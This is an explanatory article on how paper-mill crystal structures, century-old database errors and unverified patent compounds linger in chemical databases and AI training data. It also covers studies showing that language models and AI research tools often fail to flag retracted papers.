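In spring 2022, David Bimler, who investigates doubtful research under the name Smut Clyde, posted a preprint linking about 800 papers to a single paper mill. According to Chemistry World's *800 crystallography-related papers appear to stem from one paper mill*, the papers appeared between 2015 and 2022 in journals of crystallography and exotic chemistry, and all came from authors at Chinese hospitals. Bimler connected them through recycled images, oddities in the methods sections and references to irrelevant papers.

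Nobody has attributed these papers to generative AI, and Bimler posted the preprint about seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They are useful here because the response to them is unusually well recorded.

The Cambridge Crystallographic Data Centre (CCDC), which runs the Cambridge Structural Database, found 992 structures linked to the suspect papers. CCDC (2025) gives a timeline of what followed, and Rutgers Libraries' *Retraction Watch reports Cambridge Structural Database contains possibly fraudulent data* gives an early count.

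| Date | Structures retracted, out of 992 |
|---|---|
| July 2022 | 12 |
| April 2023 | 209 |
| November 2023 | 361 |
| December 2024 | 672 |
| December 2025 | 686 |

After more than three and a half years, the CCDC had retracted 69% of the structures. The CCDC and the publishers had cleared 39 other structures, and the remaining 267 were still undecided.

The delay arose mainly because the CCDC retracts a structure only after the journal has retracted the paper. Journals need evidence to retract a paper, and the preprint alone did not supply enough. CCDC's *November 2023 Update on Our Ongoing Investigations in to Structures* (2023) notes that Bimler claimed that the publications were fabricated, not that the crystal data were. Some authors never deposited the measured X-ray reflections, which made their structures especially hard to assess. *Crystallography Databases Hunt for Fraudulent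 Structures* (Singh Chawla, 2023) reported that many of the flagged structures also came from predatory journals, which often have no interest in retracting anything.

Correction is slow elsewhere too. Publishers had acted on fewer than 2% of the biomedical papers with fabricated references when Topaz's group audited them. The A-Lab paper took more than two years to correct.

The CCDC began warning people before the journals acted. Within weeks it added a note to each suspect structure in the online database, and by June 2022 it had removed these structures from its ready-made data subsets. But 715 of them were already in the desktop version of the database, where the note did not appear until April 2023, so for almost a year chemists using the desktop software could retrieve them without seeing a warning.

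In December 2025, the CCDC decided to list the 267 undecided structures without the three-dimensional positions of their atoms. A search by name or formula still finds them, but their bond lengths and angles are no longer included in the CCDC's reference collections of typical molecular geometry. For a few that look suspiciously like other entries, the CCDC also withholds the drawing of the molecule. If a journal clears a paper, the CCDC restores the full entry.

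This seems a sensible way to treat a structure that may be genuine, and it could have been done in 2022. Gregory Ferrence, a chemist at Illinois State University, told Singh Chawla that he was at first bothered that the CCDC only flagged structures. He later came to think that a database's job is to archive what journals have accepted, not to referee it again.

### How the forgeries came to light

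The deposited reflection data gave investigators evidence for their suspicions. Two different compounds should not scatter X-rays in almost exactly the same way, but by November 2023 the CCDC had found 36 suspect structures whose reflection data were almost identical to those of another entry with a different formula.

Forgers had used this method before. *Editorial* (Harrison, Simpson and Weil, 2009) reported that at least 70 structures in Acta Crystallographica Section E, mostly from 2007, were false, and that their authors had admitted it. The forgers took a genuine set of measurements, usually for a published compound, and changed one or more atoms to make a "new" compound, much like the fluorine relabelled as chlorine in the checkCIF example. In the worst case described, they made 18 structures from one set of measurements. Ton Spek discovered the fraud while testing the journal's checking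 software on its back issues.

François-Xavier Coudert, a computational chemist at the French National Center for Scientific Research, suspects that such checks catch only clumsy forgers. In 2023, before AI could write much of the code a forger would need, he told Singh Chawla that a carefully designed, physically realistic fake would probably get through. But he said such a file is hard to make, and that databases are unlikely to contain thousands more of them.

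When a structure in the Cambridge Structural Database is retracted, the CCDC deletes the atoms, the drawing and most of the text, according to its *Retractions in the Cambridge Structural Database* (2025). It keeps the publication record with a link to the retraction notice and adds the entry to a public list, which had 1,173 structures in May 2025. Nobody can make the same changes to copies that people downloaded earlier, or to papers that cite the structure. Reeves-McLaren cites an analysis of 1,292 chemistry papers retracted between 2001 and 2021, of which 58.5% involved misconduct and most had been cited. The citation count doesn't separate citations made before the retraction from those made after it.

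### Old errors that only a person would notice

The Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), which the A-Lab team used to decide which materials were unknown, contains honest errors up to a century old. Gross and Reeves-McLaren (2026), in *A century of structures*, checked 464 of its entries, all published between 1913 and 1929.

They relied mainly on a rule that links the length of a bond to its strength:

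s = exp[(R0 − R) / b]

R is the length of the bond, R0 and b are constants for the two elements, and s is the bond's valence, roughly its share of the atom's charge. The valences around an atom should add up to that charge. In table salt, each sodium ion has a charge of one and six chloride neighbours, so each bond should contribute about one sixth. The global instability index measures how far a whole structure departs from this rule, as the root-mean-square difference between the sums and the charges. Crystallographers usually recheck structures with an index above 0.20.

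Most of the early work is sound. The median index was 0.077 for structures published before 1925 and 0.168 for later ones. The 1913 structure of table salt by William Henry Bragg and his son Lawrence scored 0.005. A high score often meant only that the rule did not suit the compound. The constants were incomplete for 29% of the entries.

A few ICSD entries are wrong, and one shows how a paper's doubts can be lost when its result enters a database. In 1922, Walther Gerlach tentatively gave beryllium oxide the same structure as table salt. The sample was contaminated, the reflections were blurred, and Gerlach had to return equipment borrowed from Max von Laue before finishing the analysis. The paper acknowledged that another structure was possible, and by 1927 three other determinations had given the correct one. But the ICSD entry presented Gerlach's tentative structure as an ordinary result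 of standard quality. It remained there until a reader, Reeves-McLaren, reported it, and the database's managers agreed the same day to delete it.

Tin telluride is a clearer case. A 1927 entry gives each tin atom four neighbours instead of six, and the valences around tin add up to 4.29 instead of 2. The entry's comments field directs readers to the correct structure, but a program that downloads structures by formula will not normally read the comments. The incorrect and correct entries have the same quality label and are both linked to the Materials Project, and the correct one carries no warning about the other.

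Gross and Reeves-McLaren argue that such errors can spread further. The Materials Project recalculates the structures it takes in, which may or may not move the atoms to the right places. If it doesn't, a wrong energy enters the database, and a model such as GNoME could learn from it. Gross and Reeves-McLaren did not trace a case from an ICSD entry to a wrong prediction, so this spread is still only a possibility.

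### Six warnings that a program can read

Gross and Reeves-McLaren propose adding six flags to every ICSD entry, without deleting or changing anything already there.

| Flag | What triggers it |
|---|---|
| No R-factor | The entry lacks the usual figure for how well the structure fits the measurements |
| High instability index | The index is above 0.20 |
| Missing constants | The bond rule has no constants for some element in the structure |
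| Inconsistent energy | The calculated electrostatic energy differs by more than 5% from the sum expected from simpler compounds |
| Doubtful structure type | The comments mention a different structure or a changed symmetry |
| Doubtful neighbours | In a layered crystal, the file counts atoms in the next layer as bonded |

The high index and the comments would each flag both beryllium oxide and tin telluride. The energy flag adds little for beryllium oxide, because the wrong structure fits the trend for similar oxides. Lead iodide would trigger the last flag, because one entry gives each lead atom ten neighbours instead of six. The calculations take less than a second per structure, so the software could process the roughly 260,000 entries in hours.

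Using the flags as a filter could do harm. None of the 464 early entries has an R-factor, so a developer who dropped every entry without one would lose the Braggs' table salt structure along with the mistaken ones. Of the structures from 1925 to 1929, 43% have an index above 0.20, often for reasons unrelated to the quality of the work. Gross and Reeves-McLaren therefore want people to use the flags to decide which entries need attention. For example, a developer might leave out structures above 0.50 and give less weight to those between 0.20 and 0.50.

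The Cambridge Structural Database already lets programs filter structures by the precision of their coordinates, and the Powder Diffraction File, a collection of reference patterns, marks each pattern with a grade. These checks are good at exposing honest mistakes, but they would probably not catch a forger who starts from genuine measurements and keeps the bond lengths plausible.

### Do language models repeat retracted work?

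They do, and often without a warning, but no published test seems to cover chemistry papers alone.

Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three openly available models the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted papers that had attracted a lot of attention online. The models had no internet access, but all the papers were retracted well before the models' training data ended. The models wrongly described 82% to 88% of the papers as not retracted.

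The question may have contributed by telling the models to answer from the title and abstract. Many replied, correctly, that the text gave no sign of a retraction. Still, the models were not simply guessing, because they called 12% to 18% of the retracted papers retracted but only around 0.1% of the sound papers in a comparison set. When they recognised a retraction, they usually gave the wrong reason. For a paper on superconductivity near room temperature, one model attributed the retraction to data fabrication and poor reproducibility, but the journal's notice said that the paper misrepresented where the materials came from and how the researchers had measured them and processed the data.

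Web search only partly helped AI tools recognize retracted papers, even though the retraction notice is usually one click away. *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, 2026) tested nine free tools between June and September 2025 on 15 retracted papers, most of them medical. For each paper, the tools were asked for an overview of the topic, relevant articles, a summary, whether the paper had been retracted, and why. ChatGPT 5 did best, getting all five answers right for 8 of the 15 papers. SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, which are marketed as research tools, did not get all five right for any paper. SciSpace also included 8 of the 15 papers in its overviews without a warning.

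The scoring was strict, so an answer that called a paper "controversial" without mentioning its retraction counted as wrong. The 15 papers also included the ten most cited retracted papers, which a search is especially likely to find. Current models may do better.

How often chatbots rely on retracted papers varies widely with the question. In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, a test on stem cell research, ChatGPT-4o based 74 of 93 answers on retracted papers, Grok 3 based 53 on them, and DeepSeek only one. DeepSeek may have failed to find the papers rather than recognised the retractions. In a smaller test on medical imaging, reported in an article that the AI Incident Database reproduces, ChatGPT drew on retracted papers in 5 of 21 cases and advised caution in three.

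More seriously, models may treat false results as true. Thelwall, Lehtisaari and Katsirea (2025), in *Does ChatGPT ignore article retractions and other reliability concerns?*, had ChatGPT 4o-mini assess 217 retracted or questionable papers 30 times each. None of the 6,510 assessments mentioned a retraction or a relevant error. They also showed the model statements from the papers that later work had long since disproved, and it judged them true in well over half of cases, according to the Swiss magazine Horizons.

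Chatbots are not a safe way to check a reference list for retracted papers. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes a test in which 21 chatbots were unreliable at picking out the retracted papers from a list of 132 publications. The same prompt could also produce different answers. A program that compares each DOI with the Retraction Watch database would find retracted papers more reliably.

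### A disease that does not exist

The clearest example of a false paper feeding into AI answers and then back into the literature comes from medicine. In 2024, a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström at the University of Gothenburg invented an illness called bixonimania and described it in Medium posts and two preprints. Sharp recounts the case in a Physics World column, *In the age of AI, we must double down on the skills*.

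Preprints about an invented disease included thanks to a colleague at Starfleet Academy, from Star Trek, and one stated early on that the entire paper was made up. Chatbots still described the disease as real. Other researchers then cited one of the preprints in a peer-reviewed article, which the journal retracted over those researchers' objections.

The authors who cited the preprint may not have used AI. Sharp points out that researchers often copy a reference from another paper without opening it, and that would be enough to carry a false source into a new article. In May 2026, the preprint server arXiv announced that it would ban authors for a year if their submissions showed that they had not checked AI-written text, for example by including invented references. An author who copied such a reference from somebody else's paper could also be banned under this rule.

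### What gets into training data

The meaningless phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" is some of the best evidence that a mistake in training text can reach new papers. It seems to have arisen partly when software scanned papers from the 1950s and joined words from neighbouring columns, and partly through mistranslation from Persian, in which the words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. Researchers at the ADM+S Centre, an Australian centre for the study of automated decision-making, found that GPT-3 completed passages with the phrase, while older models did not. They call it a "digital fossil". In some papers, the phrase may come from translation rather than AI. Publishers reacted inconsistently. Elsevier first tried to justify the term and later issued a correction.

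This error was easy to trace because the phrase is strange. A wrong melting point looks like any other, so nobody could trace it through a model the same way.

Unverified compounds can also enter chemical databases through patents. US rules allow an applicant to describe examples that nobody has carried out, as long as the text doesn't present them as done, and software copies structures from patents into PubChem. The entries don't normally show whether anyone made the compound, so a company could fill a patent with computer-generated molecules that later look like known substances. The missing information also makes it hard to count such entries.

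Some errors in training data come from inconsistent calculations rather than false papers. Reeves-McLaren describes an exercise in which 61 laboratories calculated surface areas from the same 18 sets of measurements. For one porous solid, the highest answer was more than five times the lowest. Journals will not retract these values, and a model trained on them will learn the inconsistencies.

The paper-mill structures are a small problem by comparison. The Cambridge Structural Database held about 1.25 million structures in 2023, so the 992 suspect ones made up less than 0.1%. They would barely affect a model that learned general patterns from the whole database, but they could mislead one trained on a narrow class of metal complexes.

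### Will errors compound?

Reeves-McLaren and Moth-Lund Christensen warn that flaws in published data could become a permanent part of AI training sets, and that models can amplify the biases they learn. If models write false chemistry and later models learn from it, each generation could be worse than the last.

Experiments support part of this. When computer scientists trained models on the output of earlier models over several generations, the models deteriorated, though much less if the original human data was kept in the training set. In chemistry, the infrared model that Graziani and colleagues trained became less accurate as they added AI-generated spectra. That was one round of training on one kind of data, so it doesn't show errors growing from generation to generation.

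A simple model, with invented numbers, shows what the outcome depends on. Let e be the share of false statements in the text that trains one generation of models. The share for the next generation is

e(next) = (1 − c) × [(1 − s) × h + s × (e + n)]

Here s is the share of the new text that AI wrote, h is the error rate in human writing, n is the rate at which the AI adds new errors to those it learned, and c is the share of errors that curators remove each time. If h and n are both 2%, e eventually settles at these values:

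| Share of text written by AI | No curation | Curators remove half the errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 4% | 1.3% |
| 90% | 20% | 1.8% |

Errors accumulate, but they level off as long as some of the text comes from people who made measurements. They become a severe problem only when AI writes nearly everything and nobody removes mistakes. Even fairly weak curation helps a lot, because it removes some mistakes in every generation.

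The model overestimates how well curation works because it assumes that curators catch half of all errors each time, whereas real checks repeatedly catch and miss the same kinds of error. Running Manoj and colleagues' rules again, for instance, would not have caught the defective values the rules missed the first time. Errors that no check can detect will build up as if there were no curation.

The GNoME crystals in the Materials Project show how false results can spread after publication. Quantum-mechanical calculations can help curate the data by correcting wrong energies, but they can't correct the tendency to list disordered materials as ordered. A model trained on these entries will probably repeat this error in the new materials it proposes.

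False results are easier to remove from a database that records its sources than from a language model. AskChem stores a DOI with each of its claims, so a program could check the DOIs against a list of retracted papers and delete the claims that came from them. A language model doesn't record which paper a fact came from. Its developers can leave a retracted paper out of the next model's training data, but the current model will keep repeating the result unless it looks up the paper and finds the retraction.
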